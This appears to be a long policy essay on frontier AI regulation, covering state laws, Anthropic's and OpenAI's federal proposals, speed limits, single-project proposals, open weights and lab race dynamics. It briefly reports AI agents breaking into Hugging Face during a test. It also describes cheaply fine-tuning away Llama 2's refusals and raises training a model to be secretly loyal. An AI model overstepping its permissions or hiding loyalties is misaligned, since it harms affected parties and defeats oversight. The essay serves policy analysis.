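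SB 1047 would have exempted every model that cost less than $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's size. A start-up with no revenue that raised $150 million and spent it all on one training run could have had the same obligations as Google. Amodei says Anthropic objected to the threshold because it was too low.

SB 53 states an intention to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also states that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently. A leading lab therefore already does most of what the bill requires, which resembles the situation in which Salop and Scheffman expected a leading firm to profit from a rule. But the companies that have to do more under SB 53 are other very large companies that used to publish less. Anthropic might gain a little on one of them, but it is hard to see how it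 would gain on a start-up.

### Compulsory tests and the power to block a model

The state laws are mainly about disclosure. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, June 2026) proposed a federal system that went much further. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold, if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research and development spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. The dollar figures would rise with inflation.

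These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and protect their models against theft. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, question the company and publish its own verdict. Fines would grow with the company's worldwide revenue, so that a lab could no longer earn back a penalty in 18 minutes.

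Anthropic also wants governments to be able to "block or deter" dangerous models, but it offers several options for how to do this. In its main example, an agency could act if the company did not publish the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

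Under Anthropic's main example, a company that has completed its paperwork could release a model without waiting for an official to approve it, and the agency would step in if something was missing or an assessment went badly. This is less strict than the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft, to which Amodei compared the plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A law that followed the analogy literally would require a licence for each model, and would deserve more of the critics' suspicion.

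OpenAI published its federal framework eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's framework described pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurements or the institutions that would assess models. A reader of such a plan can tell which state laws would be overridden, but not which companies would take on obligations in return. Anthropic accepts pre-emption only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the specific matters that law covers.

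Sam Altman's proposal of July 2026 is even harder to apply to a particular company. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. An American-led forum would certify safety standards, countries and companies, and any country or company that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. Demis Hassabis suggested a body closer to the one that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves under federal supervision. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become compulsory.

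Under Altman's plan, even companies that never train a large model could face the threat of losing access. A start-up that builds its product on an American model would depend on its supplier, and perhaps its country, staying certified. The companies most likely to be certified early have the models everyone else wants. If they also helped to run the forum, they would have some control over their own customers and competitors. The plan therefore needs a clear rule about who sits on the forum and who can appeal.

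### Who waits under a speed limit?

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation, which he calls "an early outline". Two of them build on the June framework: testing with audits, and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's). A third extends risk assessments to models that companies train and use internally, which outsiders may never see. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he also wants the law to allow training or use to be blocked when a model's abilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match.

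The remaining principle is a speed limit. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that a significantly more capable new model could not be used to help improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait considerably. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

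Whether this protects the leading lab depends on what the new model has to be more capable than. Suppose the leader finishes a new model on 1 January and a rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April. Each lab can do research faster once it can use its new model. Without a speed limit, the leader gets a three-month head start on the faster research.

If a 90-day wait applies only to models better than any that existed before, the leader has to wait until 1 April. The rival's model only matches the leader's, so the rival can use it at once, and both labs start on the same day. If the wait instead applies to any model much better than its developer's previous one, the rival has to wait until 30 June and the leader keeps its three-month lead.

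Both versions of the rule make the leader wait 90 days, but one eliminates its head start and the other preserves it. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) describes Anthropic's own 14-day rule as covering new models that advance the frontier, which looks like the version that helps rivals. That version also fits Amodei's statement in August that he wanted to slow the best models without constraining companies that are catching up. A bill that used the other definition would be a good reason to doubt him.

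In practice, the leader would keep some of its head start because it could still use its older models for research. If it kept the new model secret, other developers would not know whether their own models were better. An agency would need confidential test results from every serious developer to decide who had to wait.

### Three companies

We can compare the thresholds by applying them to three example firms: a lab with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, a challenger with revenue of $200 million that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a start-up that adapts someone else's model for, say, dentists.

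| Rule | Lab with tens of billions | Challenger with $200 million | Start-up adapting a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, annual audit, incident reports | The same, if training cost over $100 million | Nothing, unless it used 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million |
| SB 53 (California) | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblower channel; up to $1 million per violation | Short model report, incident reports, honest statements, whistleblower protection; no civil penalty from the state | Nothing |
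| RAISE (New York) | Much the same as California; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Lighter duties, much as in California | Nothing |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same, plus registration, a fee and an annual audit from 2028; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Lighter duties, without the audit | Nothing |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Tests, six-monthly risk reports, outside evaluator, security programme; fines that grow with revenue; possible block on models | Nothing, unless it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Nothing |

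SB 53 measures a model by the computing power used in its original training run and any later changes, so the start-up's version of a huge model might count as a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the amount of computing power that qualifies a model as frontier. The natural reading is that this excludes a company doing a little extra training on someone else's model.

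Eric Miller's ten-person start-up would therefore have no obligations under any of these rules unless it had spent $100 million training a model. But if an agency restricted the model behind the start-up's product, the dentists' software might stop working even though the start-up had broken no rule. A law could reduce this danger by giving existing customers time to switch.

The three state laws require little of the challenger until it succeeds, and Anthropic's framework may require nothing. The framework would therefore exempt the challenger from the short report and incident duties that SB 53 imposes, even though the framework's computing threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's.

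### Growing into the rules

A critic can fairly answer that an exemption for companies below the frontier is no use to one that wants to compete at the frontier. That company will eventually have to train a huge model, and if it succeeds, its revenue will also pass $500 million. It will then have the same obligations as the leaders, with much less money to meet them.

Suppose compliance costs every large developer $3 million a year, mostly for audits and staff. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a lab that earns $30 billion, and 0.6 per cent for one that has just passed $500 million. The newcomer's burden is 60 times heavier relative to its revenue. It is also about 2 per cent of the cost of the $140 million training run it needed to get there, so it is unlikely to decide whether anyone enters the market. The true cost could be several times higher without changing this much. (Nobody will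 know the price of an Illinois audit until companies start buying them.)

The revenue test would miss a rich lab that has no customers. Anthropic's alternative test, $1 billion a year in spending on research and development, would cover such a lab before it sold anything. A company that can raise $1 billion a year can afford an evaluator, and the public has as much reason to worry about its models as about Google's, though some challengers would call the test a trap.

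Cheaper computing could also bring more firms under the rules. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $140 million run would cost $35 million four years later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in mid-2026.

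Many of those 200 models will come from the same few companies, and the revenue threshold will keep most newcomers out of the tier with heavier requirements. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027. But the department can only recommend changes, so a busy legislature could leave the thresholds alone for a decade. SB 1047 handled this better because a model had to cross both the computing threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, so a training run whose cost fell below $100 million would have dropped out of the law automatically.

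Exempting models that were cheap to train was also a safety flaw, because a cheap model can still be dangerous. Computing thresholds can miss dangerous models too, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law, so start-ups cannot treat today's exemption as permanent.

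### Queues and officials

Disclosure rules don't make companies queue for permission to release a model. SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day it releases a model, and no official has to approve it. A law that required approval first could create the queue that David Sacks warned about.

If a challenger spends $40 million a month on staff and computing, it would spend $120 million during a 90-day queue, which is 40 times the annual compliance bill of $3 million. The big lab would also lose money while it waited, but it would have older models to sell.

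Anthropic's June framework has no formal queue, but it could create an informal one because every covered company would need an evaluator and there are few. Anthropic concedes that a mature independent evaluation industry "does not yet exist". California's abandoned audit requirement would not have started until 2030, to allow time for more auditors to enter the field. While evaluators are scarce, the largest labs could book the best ones, and an agency could reject a smaller lab's evaluator as unqualified. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators and random assignment of the best ones in high-stakes cases. A deadline would also help. If neither the agency nor the evaluator has objected within, say, 45 days, the company should be free to release the model.

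Critics also worry about how officials will use their powers. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, called the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's November plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the people who could shut it off. He also argued that regulating labs that have "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers.

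The complaint that safeguards are missing is unfair to the June framework, which contains several. The agency might have to go to court before it could punish anyone. It could act only on the four listed failures, not on its own view of the risk, and it would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. But Anthropic says legislators can mix and match these options, so a bill could include the power to block models and leave out the court requirement. The November principles would give officials even more discretion by letting an agency lengthen a 90-day wait. Amodei has also said that more aggressive rules may become necessary if models come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". Le Pogam's fear that the powers will grow is reasonable, because the people proposing them expect that too.

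But officials already use their discretion without such a law. Axios reports that the Trump administration improvised restrictions twice in the summer of 2026, first on Anthropic's models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Institute for Law & AI complained that the government used "potentially legally questionable authorities" not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. A statute with a short list of grounds for restriction and a right of appeal might leave a challenger less exposed to officials than it is now, though a vague one could easily leave it worse off.

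### Capability or size?

Amodei's defence combines two kinds of exemption. One spares smaller companies some requirements, as SB 53 does with its $500 million revenue threshold. The other spares less capable models the stricter tests, whoever made them.

Size rules favour smaller competitors. Capability rules favour them only while their models are behind, and even then it depends on how the law defines which models are covered. If the hardest tests apply only to the best models of the day, a company that stays six months behind never has to take them. That is good for competition, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be exempt from those tests as soon as a better one appeared. If the tests apply to any model with a given dangerous ability, the leader has to take them first, but every company that catches up has to take them too. This makes more sense for safety,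 and it gives challengers no lasting advantage.

Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 supports basing thresholds on capability, and Anthropic has suggested that a capability threshold might eventually replace the computing one. If that happens, the $200 million challenger could face the same tests as the giant. The state could still keep the cost of testing from deciding who competes, by running the tests itself or paying for them from a fund to which companies contribute in proportion to revenue. Anthropic's framework mentions both government evaluation and pooled funding, but as ways to build up evaluators and keep them independent, and it does not promise small developers free tests.

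## Does the safety argument itself lead to having few builders?

None of the laws that Anthropic has supported limits how many companies may build frontier AI. Critics suspect that the reasoning behind those laws leads there anyway. David Sacks's phrase for Amodei's view, that frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, is a short version of an argument with five steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
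2. Every additional company or government that holds it adds to the risk.
3. Nobody can supervise some of those holders.
4. Therefore only a few should hold it.
5. A careful lab should be one of the few.

Someone can accept this whole argument without wanting a single builder. But most of its steps have a modest reading and a stronger one, and a lab that slips from the modest readings to the stronger ones can end up believing it should be the only builder.

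### Which AI is too dangerous to spread?

In July 2026 Anthropic published a statement on open-weight models in which Amodei described his two "nightmare scenarios". In the first, an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. In the second, people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models have goals their makers did not intend. He worries most about biology, where a model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against it would take years.

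The same statement calls models without dangerous abilities "a public good". So the argument for restriction applies only to models that can do particular harmful things, and it may not cover most of the AI that businesses use today.

The two fears also have different implications for the number of builders. If the danger is that Beijing gets ahead, it matters who leads, and a world with one builder could be the worst outcome. Only the fear of misuse and accidents gives a reason to care how many builders there are.

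### Does every new holder add risk?

If each holder independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 2 per cent with one holder, 9.6 per cent with five and 33 per cent with twenty. For n holders who each have a chance p, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This assumes that p doesn't depend on the number of holders, which is doubtful. Companies in a race may skimp on safety, which raises p. But they also test each other's models, hire each other's unhappy employees and expose each other's mistakes. If this scrutiny reduced each holder's risk from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, five holders would bring a total risk of about 1.5 per cent, less than the lone holder's 2 per cent. Nobody has measured p for an AI lab, so nobody knows which effect is larger.

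Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give a different reason to worry about having many builders. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some risky step alone. If each acts on her own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because only one person has to underestimate the danger. Suppose that releasing a certain model would be a mistake, and that each lab able to release it has an independent one-in-six chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance of a release is then 17 per cent with one lab and 60 per cent with five.

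The labs in this example have no bad motives, so good intentions do not prevent the problem. But Bostrom and colleagues favour a remedy in which each member of the group gives more weight to what the others think, instead of acting on its own judgement alone. This would leave the number of labs unchanged, but no lab would be free to decide by itself, even one that is sure it is the careful one. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, says that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

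### From a few builders to "only us"

Some holders of dangerous models cannot be supervised, such as a criminal with a downloaded copy or a government laboratory that works in secret. But a second or a tenth American company can be, if it takes the same tests as Anthropic. The safety argument therefore supports keeping dangerous models with holders whom somebody can supervise, whether there are three of them or thirty. A law that sets a standard and lets any company meet it works like safety certification for airlines, while a law that sets the number of companies works like the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided whether new airlines could enter the market.

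Anthropic usually justifies building frontier models by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. If every competitor stopped, Anthropic would lose that reason to continue and would have to explain why it should not stop too.

To move from "a few, including us" to "only us", a lab would have to believe that one builder is safer than several, that the builder should be a private company, and that it is itself the right company. No lab can be trusted to judge that last point, since they would all say yes. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the technology. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever later left too and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. So far, people who thought a careful lab should be at the frontier have mostly started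 another lab.

The temptation to be the only builder is strongest for people who expect one project to win outright. *AGI and World Government*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might change the world, describes how this might happen. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. If progress suddenly became extremely fast, the first project to build AGI could gain the power to decide what happened to everyone else. It might hand power back, "but that would be the project's choice". A lab that believes this scenario has a strong reason to come first and an equally strong reason not to trust whoever does. Forethought calls the scenario speculative and says it depends on how fast and how concentrated the progress is.

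### People who openly want a single project

The best-developed proposal for a single builder would end Anthropic's main business. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that governments create one institution by treaty and make it illegal for anyone else to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a suggested limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Later, they would track advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that had not joined.

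MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best model at the time, and redesign them until researchers could prove them safe. It would slowly make them more capable only after that, and would stop if the proof failed. Its scientists would work on computers cut off from the internet, face prison for leaking secrets and agree not to join similar projects afterwards. Member countries would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal, and would also have the consortium prevent others from illegally developing advanced AI.

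Hausenloy and colleagues admit serious weaknesses in their proposal. Several research groups with different ideas would probably make faster progress on safety than one, so they suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs might replace the single lab. Computing power may also become a poor guide to what a model can do as developers learn to build strong models with less of it. MAGIC would then have to keep lowering the limit, each time banning work that had been legal. They do not discuss whether governments would agree to the proposal.

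Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, considers a smaller step, in which the United States and its allies merge their AGI projects into one. It calls the answer "very unclear" but tentatively concludes that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

Merging would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation might calm the race without a merger. Merging could either ease or intensify the race with China. A project that pooled all the West's chips might build a longer lead and so have more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and an American government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. A single project would have fewer systems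 to defend against spies and could get the government's best security, but it would be a more attractive target.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its abuses. It could also keep its best model for itself, since it wouldn't need to sell access to keep up with rivals. Someone inside could train the model to be secretly loyal to one person, and fewer outsiders would be able to find out. Legislators could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But the project could abandon those arrangements once it was powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive.

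These objections apply even more strongly to a single private company, which would have no rivals and no council of member states above it. But even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to agree on high safety standards, and calls this "a major worry in its own right".

### The case for many builders

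Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, thinks a handful of AI companies would become complacent, as Western Union did in the American telegraph industry (*The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, 2026). Western Union bought up its competitors and then neglected its network. In the 1880s, a ten-word telegram cost 38 cents in the United States and a twenty-word telegram cost 25 cents in England, so Americans paid about three times as much per word. Frazier also thinks that buyers with a real choice would reward the safer models.

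Buyers would probably pay to avoid harm to themselves, such as a model that leaks their customers' data. But a company choosing a model for its call centre has little reason to pay extra for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to make a virus. Competition is therefore least effective at preventing harm to third parties, which is the kind of danger that safety-focused labs emphasize most.

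Frazier concedes that having more frontier labs may increase the risk of someone losing control of a model or stealing one. He prefers that risk to the "guarantee" of stagnation he sees in a concentrated market. Whether he is right depends on how bad each outcome would be. Few people would accept even a small risk of a pandemic to avoid expensive telegrams. He is more convincing when he suggests ways to bring in competitors without relaxing any safety rule, such as public data sets, shared research on training methods, and publicly funded computing power for start-ups and universities.

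The companies that signed the open letter on open weights in July 2026 argued that more builders would make AI safer. In the letter, which Willison quotes, they warned that dependence on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and that outsiders cannot always detect when a closed model has gone wrong. They argued that open weights let a broad community look for defects. Amodei replied that wide access was at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders, and that somebody should test this instead of assuming the answer.

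Experience with open-source software supports the letter only in part, because openness helps most with faults that users want fixed. When a volunteer finds a security hole in a program, its maintainers publish a correction and most users install it. If a volunteer instead finds that an open-weight model will explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer can correct the next version, but anyone who wants to make the nerve agent will keep the old version.

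Others would focus less on controlling who has AI and more on limiting the damage anyone could do with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and the check works whichever model the customer used. A follow-up from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, calls attempts to stop AI from spreading "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint and fail once one copy of a dangerous model gets out.

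Resilience has a weakness, which is that it takes time to build. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly. Its forecasters expect a profound jump in AI's abilities within two to ten years, and if they are right, the defences may not be ready. Anthropic gives half of its June 2026 framework to resilience and warns that governments cannot improvise stockpiles and disease surveillance during a crisis. Both camps therefore want these defences, which governments have been slow to build. They disagree about whether to restrict dangerous models in the meantime.

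### Why open weights are the hard case

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer supervise how people use the model. Thousands of people may download the files within hours, and the developer cannot delete or correct their copies or see what they do with them.

A closed lab can prevent misuse by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious accounts. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the filters, and there is no account to watch. The trained refusals remain, but the user can usually remove them by training the model a little more on examples of obeying requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues used one graphics processor and less than $200 to do this to the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had spent millions of dollars training and then published.

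Open-weight models matter to this dispute partly because they are not far behind the closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind. In October 2025 it used a broader index of capabilities and put the average gap at about three months. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review, uses a figure of six months. These estimates rely on benchmarks, and a developer can do well on a benchmark without matching the leader on everything else. Even so, an ability that first appears in a closed model will probably be available to download within a year, so restricting only the closed labs gives the public only that long to prepare.

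### What Amodei has said about open models

In 2023 Amodei told US senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path". In a 2025 interview he called open source a "red herring", because he cared how good a competing model was rather than whether its weights were public. Noqta (2026) reports that the 2023 remark resurfaced on X in mid-2026 and drew more than 5,000 posts over a weekend, many accusing him of using safety to protect his business. By July 2026 he was denying that he wanted a ban, and in August he wrote that good rules should "leave room for open-weights models".

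These statements are compatible, since someone can think a practice is dangerous without wanting to ban it. But the emphasis has moved from warning to reassurance. In an attack published in the Washington Examiner, Eric Miller quoted the Senate testimony as though it described Anthropic's current position, and repeated the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand's paraphrase: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

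Critics have a good economic reason for suspicion. Goldstein and Salib point out that a leading lab can charge monopoly prices only for capabilities that no open-weight model has. Other capabilities soon become cheap. OpenAI first charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) for its o3 model, then $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model. Anything that delays open-weight models by six months lets the leading labs keep their prices high for that much longer.

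For this reason, Amodei's proposed crackdown on distillation deserves more attention than the ban he does not want. Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, takes much less computing power than training from scratch, and he says it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The industry letter defends distillation as a normal way to improve and test models, but distinguishes it from misappropriation. A company may reasonably object when a competitor copies its product through thousands of fake accounts. But a vague law against distillation could slow down every developer who is catching up, American as well as Chinese. Legislators could limit the law to deception and large-scale breaches of contract, so that it doesn't cover a researcher who trains a small model on a few thousand answers.

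Amodei's safety aims and Anthropic's commercial interests also coincide on chips. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to stop smugglers from supplying them. China makes few advanced chips, so he expects this to keep its government from building the strongest models. It would also hamper the companies behind cheap rivals to Claude, such as Kimi K3. Miller argues that the controls introduced in 2022 backfired by prompting Beijing to spend billions on its own chip industry. Kimi K3 also approached American performance despite the controls, though Amodei would answer that distillation helped Chinese developers get round them. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, has at least as much money at stake on the other side. Anthropic's interest is therefore weak evidence about whether the controls work. Better evidence would be how much computing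 power Chinese developers have and how much they would have had without the controls.

### A test instead of a ban

Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for open and closed models alike, but whether the tests treat both equally depends largely on what counts as passing. Anthropic's June framework would let an agency act against a model that, as deployed by its developer, poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Under that wording, a closed lab could sell a model able to explain how to make a virus if its filters reliably blocked the explanation. An open-weight developer cannot rely on filters, so the same model would fail.

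That difference in treatment reflects a difference in danger, but it would also give closed labs the whole market for models above the line. Critics can therefore be right that the most capable open models might disappear, even though Amodei does not want to ban open weights as a category.

The framework's last resort is to restrict a model already in use. This would not work for open weights, because nobody can restrict access to files that people have already downloaded. The agency would have to decide before publication whether to restrict the model, so an effective rule for open-weight developers is closer to a licence than the framework's main example is for closed developers.

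Under a fairer rule, skilled testers would try to remove a model's safeguards, then compare what it can do with what people could already do using older open models and a search engine. Blocking a model that adds nothing to those capabilities wouldn't make anyone safer, so only a model that made a listed catastrophe substantially easier would fail. Its developer could then remove the dangerous material from the training data and try again, or offer the model through a monitored service until defences improved. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular" training as another promising approach. If a developer could confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, it could publish the rest.

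Closed labs would need an equivalent test. If someone steals and publishes a closed model's weights, the model becomes open without anyone having approved its release. A lab that wants credit for its filters should therefore have to show that it can protect its weights from theft. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to spend a lot to meet this requirement, which would not apply to open-weight developers.

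No American rule can stop a developer in another country from publishing a dangerous model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. Until testing is global, a strict American test could reduce the number of American models while doing little to reduce the number of dangerous models in the world. That is a good reason to keep the list of forbidden abilities short and to start on the defences now.

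### Would AI concentrate power anyway?

Amodei blames the scaling laws rather than regulation for the concentration of power in AI, and he doubts that open weights can reduce it enough. He says in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) that he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power has concentrated in the industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

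Goldstein and Salib reject the claim of some legal scholars that AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same two towns is mostly a waste. Training a model is similar in that it has a large upfront cost, after which each extra customer costs little. But they argue that the upfront cost should be compared with the size of the market, and that a market has room for several companies when a training run costs perhaps $1 billion, running costs are around $5 billion and revenue is more than $10 billion.

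They also doubt that popular models improve faster because they have more users, as Facebook became more useful when more people joined. Developers now improve their models mainly by setting them problems with answers that a computer can check, so they need good problems more than customers. The products also differ enough that some customers will pay for two. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. By August 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

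The essay's main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. It cites an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $590 million in six months, $350 million in a year and $125 million in two years. Catching up would still be expensive for a follower that is six months behind and relies on this effect alone, because it would pay more than half of what the leader paid.

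Goldstein and Salib draw a second reason from the same scaling laws that Amodei cites. Performance rises slowly as computing power increases, so a company that spends far less can still come close to the leader. In a well-known study from 2020, a model's prediction error rose by only about 12 per cent when its developers used a tenth of the computing power. Amodei concludes from this curve that staying in front takes enormous sums, while Goldstein and Salib conclude that a company can be nearly as good for a tenth of the money. Both are right about the curve, but how much a small lead matters depends on the task. A model that is nearly as good as the best is almost as useful for answering customers' emails, but a small lead could be decisive in finding holes in another country's computer networks or designing the next generation of AI.

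Their best example of a cheap follower is DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that beat GPT-4 for a reported training cost of just over $5 million, against more than $100 million for GPT-4. They acknowledge that the $5 million excludes the research that made the model possible. If followers also save money by distilling the leaders' models, a successful crackdown on distillation would make the market less competitive than they expect.

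A market can also have healthy competition and still concentrate power. Goldstein and Salib count about four companies at the frontier and think that may be close to the ideal number for innovation. In their scenario for 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and together do 6 per cent of the world's work. Competition holds their profits to 1 per cent of revenue, but the companies are still "immensely powerful". This outcome could satisfy someone worried about prices but not someone worried about who controls the technology.

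If Amodei is right about scaling, Anthropic can become one of very few builders without the government's help, which weakens the theory that it lobbies for rules to achieve this. That would also give the public more reason to want rules that bind Anthropic. If the law review essay is right, competitors will keep catching up unless something stops them, and a lab that wanted to be the only builder would need the law to stop them. In that case, critics should look hardest at anything that would slow competitors down, starting with the details of the rules on distillation and open-weight testing.

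## Why do labs ask for rules instead of slowing down by themselves?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of its most capable models, and Altman agreed with him. David Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied the next day that they should "go ahead". In his post, which the conservative website Townhall (2026) quotes, Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most capable AI, so they could slow down whenever they liked without a regulator's permission or an exemption from antitrust law.

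Sacks also doubted that slowing down would be a sacrifice. In July, during an internal test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Sacks thought customers would now pay for reliability, and that a lab whose product enabled a serious cyberattack could expect enormous lawsuits. If the two companies demanded their preferred law before slowing down, he would treat the campaign as "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

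A company that believes its own warnings can act on them before Congress does. This is a better challenge than Baker's rumour, because readers can judge the response without guessing at Amodei's private thoughts.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that 1,224 people at frontier companies signed a letter in July saying that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among the signers.

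The signatories disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested in 2023 that developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI improved each year.

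### A game between two labs

In a simple example, two labs must each choose between holding back and proceeding at full speed. Each lab's score combines everything it cares about, including money, influence and safety. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both proceed, each scores 1, because neither gets ahead and both take bigger risks. If only one proceeds, it wins the market and scores 4, while the other scores 0.

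| One lab's choice | Its score if the other holds back | Its score if the other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Proceed | 4 | 1 |
| Proceed and pay a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

If its rival holds back, a lab scores 4 by proceeding and 3 by holding back. If its rival proceeds, the lab scores 1 by proceeding and 0 by holding back. Proceeding is better in both cases, so both labs proceed and score 1 each, although they could have scored 3 each by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

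Suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 on any lab that proceeds. If its rival holds back, a lab scores 3 by holding back and 2 by proceeding. If its rival proceeds, it scores 0 by holding back and −1 by proceeding. So both labs hold back, avoid the penalty and score 3 each. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. A lab can therefore honestly want a law that would penalize it for proceeding, but it needs the law to cover its rival too. If the penalty applied to only one lab, that lab would hold back and score 0, while the other would proceed and score 4.

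Sacks is in effect objecting that lawsuits and lost customers already provide the penalty. Amodei supports keeping existing liability law but thinks it is not enough alone, and thezvi agrees. Courts award damages after the harm, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. The labs' behaviour also suggests that the existing penalty is too small to stop them. ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models after publicly calling for a slowdown.

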